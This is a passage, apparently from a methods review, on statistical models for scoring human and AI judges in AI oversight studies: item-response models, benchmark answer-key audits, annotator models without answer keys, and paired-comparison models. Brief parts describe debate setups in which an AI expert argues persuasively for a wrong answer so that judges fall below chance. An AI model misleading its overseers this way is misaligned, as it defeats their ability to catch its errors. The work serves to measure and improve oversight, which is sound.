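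In the two-parameter model, the raw score is also no longer sufficient for estimating a judge's skill. In the log-probability of the judge's row, θ multiplies the sum of the discriminations of the questions answered correctly, so the sufficient statistic is this weighted score. Suppose four questions have difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. One judge answers only the two high-discrimination questions correctly, and another answers only the two low-discrimination questions correctly. Both have a raw accuracy of 50%. The Rasch model gives both a skill of 0, but the two-parameter model gives the first judge 0.86 and the second −0.86. The two-parameter model can therefore rank judges differently from raw accuracy even when they all answer the same questions.

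One drawback is that the difference between two judges in logits is now the discrimination a times the difference in their skills, so it varies from question to question. Questions also no longer have a fixed order of difficulty. In the table, a judge with a skill of −1 finds the question with discrimination 0.5 easier than the one with discrimination 2, and a judge with a skill of 1 finds it harder. The simple cancellation that impressed Frisch no longer holds. The weights must also be estimated, which takes many more answers per question than estimating difficulties does.

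### Changing the model or discarding the questions

Statisticians have argued for decades about what to do when questions don't fit the Rasch model. *Controversy and the Rasch model* (2004) traces the argument to the 1960s, when some saw the model as a special case of item-response models and others saw it as essentially different.

Researchers who see the Rasch model as a special case of more general item-response models treat the choice between them as an ordinary statistical decision. If questions differ in discrimination, the researcher should use a model that lets them differ. *The Rasch Model Still Does Not Fit* takes this view and argues that analysts who fit only the Rasch model cannot explore their data properly.

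Rasch's followers start from what a measurement should be. Andrich (2002), in *Understanding resistance to the data-model relationship in Rasch's paradigm*, bases the case for the model on the requirement that comparisons between people be independent of the questions, not on whether the model fits any data set. In his view, if a question breaks this requirement, the fault lies with the question, and the test-maker should examine it and perhaps drop it. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, compare a more permissive model to a grammar that allows ungrammatical sentences, and object to models that "legitimate just any kind of data".

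The Rasch side has a good argument when an examiner is building a test and can write new questions, because dropping a vague question then loses little. But Stanford AIMS Lab, although sympathetic to the Rasch model, warns that a researcher who deletes enough questions can almost always make the rest fit, even if the data are noise.

In oversight studies, some questions fit the Rasch model badly because a false argument is especially convincing to careful readers. A developer who wants to know whether a protocol catches an AI's errors most needs to know about these questions. Removing them would give a tidier scale of judge skill but make the protocol look better than it is. It seems best to use the model to find questions that don't fit, read them, and remove only those with an identifiable defect. Researchers should report the protocol's raw accuracy on all the remaining questions, including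 those that mislead good judges.

### When better judges do worse

The last row of the discrimination table describes a question on which the chance of a right answer falls as skill rises. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo call such questions abstruse and say a well-chosen set should contain none. Analysts usually suspect that the answer key is wrong. A judge who has an 88% chance of finding the true answer to a two-option question has only a 12% chance of matching a key that marks the other option as correct, so a wrong key lowers the best judges' scores most.

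Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea to search for wrong keys. They gave 114 AI models, released between 2023 and 2026, nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for testing AI). In four of the benchmarks, the models acted as judges, picking the best of two or four responses.

They didn't look for negative discriminations directly. Their model has two further numbers for each question, a floor c and a ceiling d:

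p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

They required a > 0, so the curve normally rises from c to d. They fitted the model to each question twice, once with the ceiling d fixed at 1 and once at 0. With a ceiling of 0, the curve can only fall, so stronger models become less likely to match the answer key. They flagged a question if the falling curve fitted better, and ranked the flagged questions by how much better it fitted.

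This flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions left after removing ties and questions on which all the models agreed. One answer key wrongly marked as better a response claiming that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Other errors came from automatic labelling rules or from uncorrected mistakes in older benchmarks.

Land and Bikel compared their ranking with several simpler ones. The figures below are the share of the highest-ranked questions that had a wrong answer key, leaving out questions with no clear best answer.

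| Method of ranking suspect questions | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling curve against rising curve | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| How many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Lowest discrimination in a two-parameter model | 95.0% | 72.5% |
| How many of all the models disagree with the key | 80.0% | 73.5% |

Counting failures among all the models mostly finds hard questions. Knowing which models failed helps more, and asking only the ten strongest gets most of that benefit. The two-parameter item-response model does well at the very top of the list but then falls behind.

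The main weakness of these figures is that an AI model, GPT-5.4, decided which answer keys were wrong. It may make the same mistakes as the other strong models whose disagreement produced the flags. Removing it from the 114 barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out errors that all strong models share. Work by Truong and colleagues (2025), described by Stanford AIMS Lab, provides some independent support. They looked for questions on which success was associated with poor results on other questions, a pattern inconsistent with the Rasch model. Human experts confirmed defects in up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions, including one whose key treated exponential depreciation as linear.

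A falling curve can also mean that the question misleads able judges. Land and Bikel flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers two other experts had to reproduce. If the keys are correct, as Land and Bikel assumed, weak models guessed roughly at random on these six questions while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong answer. The responses alone can't distinguish this from a wrong key, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review the question, not to change its key.

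This audit would be hard to repeat with human judges. The method's precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 85% with 15 models and to 71% with seven, and Rahman and colleagues had fewer than four debates per claim. Human judges may also be too similar. If their skills have a standard deviation of 0.29 logits, as in the data of Recchia and colleagues, then on a question of average difficulty with a discrimination of −1, the stronger half would be right about 44% of the time and the weaker half about 56%. Even with 106 judges, that gap of about 11 points would have a standard error of about 10.

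### Guessing and false arguments

In most oversight studies, the judge chooses between two answers, so someone who knows nothing is still right half of the time. The Rasch curve ignores this and falls toward zero for weak judges. The usual remedy is the three-parameter model, which adds a floor c:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

With c set at 50%, a judge whose skill equals the question's difficulty is right 75% of the time. One interpretation is that the judge knows the answer half the time and guesses otherwise.

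The floor can greatly change the estimated differences between judges. The next table shows how far a judge's skill lies above the questions' difficulty, assuming that all the questions are equally hard and have a discrimination of 1.

| Raw accuracy | 55% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch model | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| With a 50% floor | −2.20 | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

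Both models rank the judges in the same order, but the Rasch model, which has no floor, places the weaker judges much closer together. The gap between 55% and 75% accuracy is 0.90 logits in the Rasch model and 2.20 with the floor.

Guessing also makes each answer less informative. Under the three-parameter model, a right answer counts toward the judge's skill in proportion to the chance that it came from knowledge. On a two-option question, that chance is two-thirds for a judge whose skill matches the question's difficulty. It is about a fifth for a judge two logits lower, because most of that judge's right answers are guesses. When skill and difficulty match, a two-option question provides only a third of the information that the Rasch model attributes to it. The standard errors in the example of judges A and B are therefore too small if the questions had two options and the judges were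 guessing.

The data may not show whether a floor is needed. Both rows of the table above fit the same accuracies perfectly, but a judge who is right 75% of the time has skill well above the questions' difficulty in one row and equal to it in the other. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) shows more generally that the Rasch model and the three-parameter model can fit the same answers equally well but lead to very different conclusions about guessing. Asking judges for a probability instead of a choice avoids part of the problem, because a judge with no idea can answer 50%.

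Fixing the floor at 50% causes a different problem in debates and consultancies, where an expert who argues well for the wrong answer can make judges do worse than chance. On one story in an oversight study, only 29% of judges were right. A curve that starts at 50% can't produce that result, however low the judges' skill. Land and Bikel let the floor vary for this reason, noting that it can lie below chance when a wrong option attracts the models. Fixing it at chance hurt their search for wrong answer keys more than any other restriction they tried, but that doesn't show how much a fixed floor would distort estimates of skill.

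The Rasch model can at least fit the 29% by treating the question as very hard. But it then predicts that the weakest judges do worst, which may be wrong. A judge who doesn't follow the argument at all might guess and be right half the time. A somewhat better judge follows the argument, believes it and gets the answer wrong, while an expert sees the flaw. As skill rises, accuracy would then fall and later recover. None of these models can fit that pattern, because each of their curves either only rises or only falls.

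## The case for annotator models when the right answer is unknown

Item-response models need an answer key, but the questions where oversight matters most don't have one. For example, a developer who asks people to check an AI model's new mathematical proof may have only their verdicts. The developer can fit an annotator model to those verdicts without an answer key.

The best-known annotator model comes from medicine. Several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different answers, and nobody knows which is correct. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. Researchers have since applied their model to dental X-rays, astronomical images and the work of online labellers.

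In the Dawid-Skene model, each question has a true label that nobody observes. A label's prevalence is the share of questions for which it is the true label. Each judge has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each label when each label is true. If the task is to accept or reject an AI answer, the matrix reduces to sensitivity, the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of incorrect answers the judge rejects. The model also assumes that judges err independently given the true label, an assumption that fails if they share a blind spot.

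### Weighing three votes

Suppose we know how accurate three judges are. One is right 90% of the time and says the answer is A. The other two are each right 60% of the time and say B. If A is true, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is true, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B are equally common, the odds are therefore 4 to 1 for A, a probability of 80%, even though the majority chose B.

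Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote in which each judge's weight is the logit of their accuracy. A judge with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41, so six of the weaker judges are needed to outvote the stronger one.

The calculation also includes a term for prevalence, or how common each label is. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three annotators choose label 1, which is true of only 20% of items, and the third and most reliable annotator chooses label 2. The probability that label 1 is correct is 11%. If the labels had been equally common, it would have been about 34%, so label 2 would still have been more likely, but by a smaller margin.

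### Estimating accuracy without a key

The judges' accuracy can't come from a key, but it leaves traces in how often they agree. Suppose there are two possible labels, and two judges have accuracies p and q whichever label is true. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is pq + (1−p)(1−q). This rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The 90% judge agrees with each 60% judge on 58% of questions, and the two 60% judges agree with each other on 52%. The agreement rate between two judges gives one equation with two unknown accuracies, so we can't tell which judge is better. Adding a third judge gives us three equations with three unknowns. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so the strong judge's accuracy p satisfies (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives p = 90%.

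This depends on small differences in agreement rates. The weak judges agree only two percentage points more often than they would by flipping coins, and over 100 questions chance typically shifts an agreement rate by five points.

Dawid and Skene needed a method for any number of judges and labels. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the judges:

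1. Guess the true label of each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how common each label is and how often each judge gives each label when each label is true.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each label on each question, as in the three-vote example. This is the expectation step.
4. Recount the prevalences and confusion matrices using the probabilities. A question with an 80% chance of being A counts as 0.8 of an A question and 0.2 of a B question. This is the maximisation step.
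5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

If our three judges vote on 100 questions exactly as their accuracies predict, they all agree on 34. The strong judge disagrees with both others on 18, and each weak judge does so on 24. Measured against the majority vote, the strong judge looks 82% accurate and each weak judge 76%, so the first round starts with nearly equal accuracy estimates. Where the strong judge is alone, the first expectation step gives that judge's answer a probability of only 31%.

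But the strong judge agrees with each weak judge more often than the weak judges agree with each other, so it gains weight with every round. In the sixth round, the estimated probability that the strong judge is right when it disagrees with all the others passes 50%, and its answers begin to overrule the majority. After ten rounds, the estimated accuracies are 78% for the strong judge and 63% for the weak ones. The estimates take several hundred more rounds to come within a point of the true values, 90% and 60%. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", although it can also settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution.

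With few judgments, the estimates often land on exactly 0 or 1. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that this happened in Dawid and Skene's own results. This is a problem because if a judge's estimated chance of calling a true A "B" is zero, a single B from that judge rules out A, whatever the other judges say.

Pullin and colleagues, who wrote a software package for these models, avoid this with a prior, an assumption about the judges that the data can revise. Their default acts roughly like eight imaginary judgments for each true label, 60% of them correct. If a judge correctly labelled all ten questions known to be A, their estimated accuracy on those questions would be 82% instead of 100%. The user's guide to Stan, the statistical language the package uses, suggests a prior equivalent to five correct judgments and one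 wrong one when there are two labels, which would give 94%. With ten judgments per label, the choice of prior can therefore shift an estimated accuracy by 12 points.

### When all the labels could be reversed

The equation (2p − 1)² = 0.64 has a second solution, p = 10%. In that solution, the other two judges are right 40% of the time, and the true label of every question is the opposite of its label in the first solution. Both solutions give every combination of votes the same probability, so we can't tell which is correct from the votes, however many we collect.

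Researchers choose between solutions by assuming that judges do better than chance. Starting EM from the majority vote usually leads to the solution in which most judges are mostly right. A prior like Pullin and colleagues' makes the reversed solution less probable. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) require every judge in the model to accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

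This is reasonable for most labelling work. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of deliberately wrong labels in any data they had collected, though they warn that the model can't separate truth from lies if too many annotators are adversarial. In oversight, an AI expert may argue for the wrong answer, and even honest judges can fall below chance. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges were right only 41% of the time before the debate began. Starting from the majority vote could have given many of those claims the wrong label.

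The sounder remedy is to include some questions with known answers. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) did this when inferring which documents were relevant to a search. Known answers establish which label is which and let us measure the judges' accuracy directly. If a judge is right 80% of the time, their score on 30 such questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. But in oversight, the questions experts can settle are probably easier than the rest, so judges' scores on them may overstate their accuracy on other questions.

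### A judge who accepts too much

A confusion matrix also shows the direction of a judge's errors, which a single skill number does not. Judge C below accepts almost anything that looks plausible, while Judge D errs equally in both directions.

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct answers | 95% | 75% |
| Rejects incorrect answers | 55% | 75% |
| Raw accuracy when 50% of answers are correct | 75% | 75% |
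| Raw accuracy when 75% of answers are correct | 85% | 75% |
| Raw accuracy when 25% of answers are correct | 65% | 75% |
| Evidence from an acceptance | 2.1 to 1 that the answer is correct | 3 to 1 |
| Evidence from a rejection | 11 to 1 that the answer is incorrect | 3 to 1 |

Which judge looks better depends on how often the AI is right. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, where 75% of the AI's answers were correct, C would have scored ten points higher than D. A developer worried about rare, serious errors would prefer D, who catches more of them. But a rejection from C is much stronger evidence of an error than one from D. An annotator model takes this difference into account, so it can still learn a lot from a judge with a strong bias and mediocre accuracy.

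The model also identifies judges whose labels carry no information. Han and colleagues give the example of a rater with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity, who says "yes" to 40% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. The two probabilities cancel, so this rater's label has no effect on the model's estimate of whether an answer is correct, whereas a majority vote would count it in full.

A whole group of judges can also share a bias. The New York judges who questioned GPT-4 as a consultant were less accurate when it was right than when it was wrong, so as a group they were, if anything, too suspicious.

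### Too much confidence on hard questions

The original model has no term for question difficulty. If a judge is 90% accurate on questions with a given true label, the model gives that judge a 90% chance of being right on each one, however obscure it is.

In the earlier example, three votes gave A a probability of 80%. If the question is so hard that all three judges have only a 55% chance of getting it right, the strong judge's vote counts no more than the others', and the probability of A falls to about 45%. The Dawid-Skene calculation would still give 80%, because it uses each judge's average accuracy over all the questions.

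Difficulty also distorts the estimates of skill. Suppose five judges are each right on 95% of the easy half of the questions and 65% of the hard half, or 80% overall. Any two of them agree on 72.5% of questions. From this, the agreement formula estimates their accuracy at 84%, because the easy questions make them agree more often than judges with 80% accuracy and independent errors would. When four of the five agree, the model gives their answer a 99.2% probability of being correct. Such majorities are actually right 91.4% of the time, so their error rate is more than ten times the model's estimate.

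Passonneau and Carpenter describe a collection of news text, which one of them helped to label, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. The annotators therefore agreed on wrong answers more often than their general accuracy would suggest. For their main result, Passonneau and Carpenter used the Dawid-Skene model to label the meanings of words from up to 25 online annotators per example. The model assigned its label a high probability for most examples, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Some of that confidence is probably justified, since 25 opinions provide more evidence than two. But a model that ignores question difficulty would also produce high probabilities on some examples where the annotators shared a mistake.

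### Multiplying by ease or subtracting difficulty

Whitehill and colleagues proposed an early repair in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). Their model, GLAD, gives each judge a skill and each question an ease, and multiplies them:

logit(p) = skill × ease

Ease is always positive. As it approaches zero, the logit does too, so every judge's chance of being right approaches 50%. The Rasch model instead subtracts difficulty from skill, so every judge's chance of being right approaches 0% as questions get harder.

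This difference mostly affects how well the model fits when there is an answer key, but without one it can change which answer the model rates as most probable. The table shows the 90% judge and the two 60% judges on an ordinary question, and then on a harder one under each model. The last column gives the probability that A is correct when the strong judge says A and both weak judges say B.

| Model and question | Strong judge | Each weak judge | Probability of A |
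|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, either model | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| GLAD, ease 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 67% |
| GLAD, ease 0.1 | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| Rasch, difficulty 1 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Rasch, difficulty 2 | 55% | 17% | 97% |

Harder questions make the result less certain in GLAD, as common sense suggests, but more certain under the Rasch model. If a weak judge has only a 17% chance under that model of choosing correctly between answers A and B, the judge's vote for B is good evidence for A.

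The subtraction also creates a second version of the reversed-label problem, within a single question. When every judge says A, A may be true and the question easy, or B may be true and the question so hard that everyone gets it wrong. We can only choose between these explanations by assuming how common such hard questions are. This ambiguity doesn't arise in GLAD if all the judges have positive skill, because no question can lower their chance of being right below 50%.

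That is a weakness when a question misleads people, as can happen when there are good arguments for a wrong answer. GLAD would treat a question with a confident wrong majority as easy. It also can't reproduce the case in which all three judges fall to 55%. GLAD keeps the judges' weights in the same proportion however hard the question is, so the strong judge always outvotes the other two. The probability of A therefore never drops below 50%, so GLAD corrects the overconfidence in that example but still favors the wrong side.

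### Combining difficulty with confusion matrices

Han and colleagues' paper, earlier titled *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combines item-response terms and a confusion matrix in one model for yes-or-no ratings. As in the three-parameter model, each question has a difficulty b, a discrimination a and a guessing floor c, but each judge has two skills instead of one. These are sensitivity, which applies when the true answer is "yes", and specificity, which applies when it is "no", both in logits. The floor keeps a weak judge's accuracy from falling to 0% on hard questions, and a prior on b makes extreme difficulties improbable.

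Fixing some of these numbers gives simpler models. Setting c = 0, a = 1 and b = 0 leaves only each judge's two skills, which is the Dawid-Skene model. Giving each judge one skill instead of two produces the ordinary item-response models, still without an answer key. GLAD, which multiplies skill by ease, is another special case. Han and colleagues could therefore add or remove one feature at a time and see what it contributed.

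They fitted these models to two well-known sets of ratings. In one, five dentists looked for decay in about 4,000 X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether one sentence implied another. Each worker saw only some of the roughly 3,000 sentence pairs. The researchers simulated new ratings from each fitted model and checked whether they resembled the real ones, for instance in how many "yes" votes each X-ray received. They also tested the models by predicting each rating from all the rest.

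The model that predicted best on both data sets had difficulty, discrimination, and separate sensitivity and specificity, but no guessing term. Item-response models with only one skill per judge predicted clearly worse, so the direction of a judge's errors mattered. On the X-rays, the Dawid-Skene model also had separate sensitivity and specificity, but it fitted badly because it predicted too many split votes. Adding difficulty brought the predictions close to the real distribution of votes. On the sentence pairs, no model fitted the ratings closely. Han and colleagues attributed this to the much larger number of workers, who each gave few ratings and more of whom were careless.

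This is good evidence that the model should include difficulty, but both tests measure how well a model accounts for the votes. A model that predicts votes better doesn't necessarily identify more true answers. If all five dentists tend to miss the same kind of decay, the model that best predicts their votes will miss it too.

Han and colleagues also looked at how to use the results when the labels train another model, as they do in AI development. In a simulation with 1,024 training examples, training on the estimated probabilities worked much better than training on the most probable label. Even drawing a label at random according to its probability worked better than always choosing the most probable one, because it preserved some information about which labels were doubtful. Overconfidence therefore does more harm than it first seems to, since a doubtful label with a stated probability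 of 99% trains a model almost as strongly as a certain one.

All of these models assume that each question has one right answer. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) drops this assumption for some questions. Its model gives each question a difficulty, which affects whether workers report what they believe to be true, and a subjectivity, which lets the truth itself differ from worker to worker. The model predicted correct answers and unseen responses better than five alternatives on several partly subjective data sets. In oversight, however, such a model could treat a split over a factual claim as a matter of taste. Rahman and colleagues' judges, for example, split according to their earlier views on COVID-19.

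### AI judges and small evaluation sets

In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) compared six annotator models that differ in how they handle skill, difficulty and the pooling of information across annotators. They considered such models better than majority voting for finding the right labels. But most of this evidence comes from large labelling projects, and an oversight study may have only a few dozen questions.

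Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested several annotator models on sets as small as that. Five AI models acted as judges and rated news summaries, conversational replies and translations, mostly on five-point scales. No method used human ratings to combine the judges' scores. Ahn then measured how closely the order of the items by combined score matched their order by human rating, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The table gives the result for the plain average of the judges' ratings, then how far each annotator model was above or below it. The rows for 50 items are averages over 50 random subsets.

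| Items rated | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 summaries | 0.521 | +0.034 | +0.024 | +0.012 | +0.035 |
| 50 summaries | 0.526 | +0.003 | +0.017 | +0.020 | +0.024 |
| 360 replies | 0.672 | +0.023 | +0.013 | +0.018 | +0.033 |
| 50 replies | 0.668 | +0.010 | +0.012 | +0.014 | +0.028 |
| 19,725 translations | 0.416 | +0.007 | +0.003 | +0.002 | +0.010 |
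| 50 translations | 0.402 | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.002 | +0.007 |

The Dawid-Skene model beat the plain average by 0.034 on the full set of summaries but by only 0.003 on 50 summaries, and it did worse than the average on 50 translations. With five possible ratings, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells. On 50 summaries, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations, compared with 25% on the full set. MACE describes each judge by how often they answer carelessly and what they answer when they do. MACE and GLAD both have fewer numbers to estimate than Dawid-Skene, and their performance dropped less on the smaller sets.

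AGORA, Ahn's own method, is a different kind of item-response model. It gives each item a quality q, and the log-odds that judge j rates the item k or higher are αq − t, where α measures how closely the judge's ratings follow quality and t is the judge's threshold for a rating of k. A harsh judge has high thresholds, and a judge who rates at random has an α near zero and almost no influence on the quality estimates. With five possible ratings, the model has only five parameters per judge. It has no separate difficulty parameter for each item, so an item is hard to rate only in the sense that its quality lies close to a threshold.

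AGORA's lead over the plain average is smaller than it appears in the table. Ahn also drew 30 random groups of five from a pool of 14 AI judges. On 50 items, AGORA averaged 0.518 against 0.510 for the plain average on summaries, 0.718 against 0.715 on replies, and 0.442 for both on translations. The Dawid-Skene model did worse than the plain average on all three tasks. When judges are about equally good and there are few items, estimating the judges' skill helps very little and can make the results worse.

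Annotator models help when some judges are bad. When Ahn added up to eight judges who rated summaries at random, the plain average's score fell from 0.536 to 0.436. The Dawid-Skene model fell from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. A researcher can detect this situation without an answer key by checking whether some judges agree with the rest much less than others do. On 60 random groups, AGORA gained more over the plain average when agreement was more uneven.

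Two features of the comparison probably made the Dawid-Skene model look worse than it had to. The model treated the five ratings as unrelated categories, so a 4 was no closer to a 5 than a 1 was. Ahn also ran EM for only ten rounds, which in the three-judge example left the estimate of the strong judge's accuracy at 78% instead of 90%. But the AI judges in the comparison were better than the weak judges in that example, so the estimates of their accuracy may have converged in fewer rounds.

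Most oversight decisions also have only two possible labels, which removes AGORA's main advantage. A two-by-two confusion matrix has four cells, but each row must add up to 100%, so there are only two numbers to estimate. AGORA would also need two, one for α and one for the threshold. With yes-or-no verdicts on a few dozen questions, the choice between these models should therefore matter less than whether several judges saw each question and whether a few of the answers are known.

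## The case for paired-comparison models with a term for each judge

Annotator models assume that each question has one true label, but much of the feedback that AI developers collect consists of people choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers use these choices to build a reward model, which scores an AI's responses during training. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. In one example, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One AI model answered Jacob Zuma. The user preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

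That question had a correct answer, but many comparisons are partly a matter of taste. The standard statistical model for such choices, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, covers both cases. It gives each response a quality s, and the chance p that a judge prefers response i to response j is

logit(p) = s(i) − s(j)

This is the Rasch model with the rival response's quality in place of the question's difficulty, so the researcher again has to choose a zero point.

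### Difficulty as closeness

The Bradley-Terry model has no separate number for difficulty. A comparison is hard when the two responses are close in quality, and if they are equal, judges pick each response half the time.

Bradley-Terry needs few parameters because it gives each item a single quality. One of the data sets discussed below has 28 items, which form 378 pairs, with about 11 comparisons per pair. A model with a difficulty for every pair would estimate 378 numbers, while Bradley-Terry estimates 27, since one item's quality serves as the zero point. Bradley-Terry also corrects for the strength of an item's rivals, since an item that wins 60% of its comparisons against strong rivals may be better than one that wins 70% against weak ones.

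The drawback for oversight is that the model estimates quality as judges perceive it, so it can't represent a pair in which one response is much better but the difference is hard to see. If one of two mathematical proofs contains a subtle error that most judges miss, their votes will split about evenly, and the model's quality estimates for the two proofs will be similar.

The plain model also treats all judges alike, because its equation has no term for the judge. Liu and colleagues note that feedback differs between annotators, but the standard method for fitting a reward model gives a careless annotator's choice as much weight as an expert's.

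Ignoring differences between judges can reverse a ranking, much as unequal questions reversed the raw scores of judges A and B. Suppose response X is better than Z by 1, and Y is better than Z by 1.5. Sharp judges, who respond to differences 1.5 times as strongly as the equation predicts, compare X with Z and pick X 82% of the time. Weaker judges, who respond half as strongly as the equation predicts, compare Y with Z and pick Y 68% of the time. The plain model then ranks X above Y, although Y is better.

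### Careless judges and insensitive judges

There are two common ways to add the judge. Chen and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT in 2013 for paid online workers. It gives each judge a probability η of reporting their true preference and a probability 1 − η of reporting the reverse. If B is the chance of picking response i under the plain model, the judge picks it with probability

p = ηB + (1 − η)(1 − B)

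Other models give each judge a multiplier γ on the difference in quality:

logit(p) = γ × (s(i) − s(j))

This is the discrimination parameter of the two-parameter item-response model, applied to the judge instead of the question. The table shows how often each kind of judge picks the better response.

| Difference in quality | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
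| Crowd-BT judge, η = 0.9 | 50% | 68% | 86% | 89% |
| Judge with multiplier 0.8 | 50% | 69% | 92% | 98% |

The two judges are almost identical on close pairs but differ on easy ones. As the answer becomes more obvious, the judge with the multiplier approaches 100%, while the Crowd-BT judge never gets above 90%. Crowd-BT therefore suits a judge who sometimes clicks without reading, and a multiplier suits a careful judge who can't see small differences.

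The choice of model affects how much a judge's other decisions count. Suppose a judge picks the better response in 90% of pairs with a difference of 5. To fit this, the multiplier model needs a multiplier of 0.44, which implies 61% accuracy on pairs with a difference of 1. Crowd-BT, which treats the errors as carelessness, predicts 69%. If the judge is just careless, the multiplier model gives too little weight to their opinion on close pairs.

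Researchers can test this by including obvious pairs. On 50 pairs with a difference of 5, the Crowd-BT judge in the table would make about five errors and the other judge about one.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that multipliers suit AI judges better, because AI models rarely give deliberately wrong answers and mainly differ in how well they detect small differences. This seems reasonable, but an AI judge that tends to favour the first response can also make mistakes on easy pairs. Human judges in oversight studies may get tired or skim, so Crowd-BT could well suit some of them better.

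### Why the multipliers need a fixed scale

Doubling all the differences in quality and halving all the multipliers leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the data can't determine the scale. The same is true of the discriminations in the two-parameter model. Xu and colleagues prove that the scale and the zero point are the only ambiguities, as long as at least two items differ in quality. If all the items were equally good, every judge would choose at random and nobody could estimate the multipliers.

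They fix the scale by setting the geometric mean of the multipliers to 1, so a multiplier of 0.8 means a judge is 80% as sensitive as the panel's typical judge.

Models with a multiplier for each judge also have the reversed-label problem of the annotator models, because reversing the whole ranking and flipping the sign of every multiplier leaves the predictions unchanged. Requiring positive multipliers rules this out. In Crowd-BT, the equivalent change is to reverse the ranking and replace every η with 1 − η.

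Crowd-BT doesn't otherwise need a fixed scale, because η caps a judge's accuracy in a way that rescaling the qualities can't reproduce. But the cap is only noticeable on easy pairs. When two responses differ in quality by 0.5, a judge with an η of 0.9 picks the better one 60% of the time, as would a perfectly reliable judge if the difference were 0.4. If all the pairs are close, it is hard to tell whether errors come from unreliable judges or from similar responses.

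### Agreement with a common ranking

The model estimates the judge terms from the same choices it uses to estimate the qualities. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, by Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), does this in a model called BBQ. Each judge makes an informed choice with probability q and flips a coin otherwise. This is Crowd-BT with q = 2η − 1, so an η of 0.9 corresponds to a q of 0.8. Because q can't be negative, BBQ can ignore a judge's choices but can't count them as evidence for the option the judge rejected.

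BBQ uses the expectation-maximisation method described for annotator models. It starts with rough estimates of the qualities and of each judge's q, and uses them to calculate the probability that each choice was informed. Suppose a judge has a q of 0.8, and the current estimates give one item a 95% chance of winning an informed comparison. The probability that the judge's choice was informed is 88% if they pick that item and 29% if they pick the other. The judge's new q is roughly the average of these probabilities over all their choices. BBQ then re-estimates the qualities, giving less weight to choices that were probably coin flips, and repeats the process.

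A judge therefore gets a high q by agreeing with the ranking the judges jointly produce. If most judges favour long responses, the model will rate long responses highly, and a judge who ignores length will look unreliable. Xu and colleagues warn that their multiplier is not "a measure of objective correctness". Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), who test a similar model in *Who can we trust?*, say that without known answers one cannot tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. A high q is good evidence of skill only if we already have reason to trust the common ranking.

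### Tests with human raters

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on people's comparisons of chatbots and of image-compression methods. They repeatedly drew random samples of the raters, fitted each model to the sample, and checked whether its top-ranked item matched the top item in a reference ranking. The reference was a public leaderboard for some data sets and the ranking from the full data for others. The table shows how often each model's top item matched.

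| Data | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 chatbots | 1,977 | 53 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| 8 image methods | 40 | 38 | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| 28 image methods, all raters | 112 | 36 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| – screened raters only | 50 | 40 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
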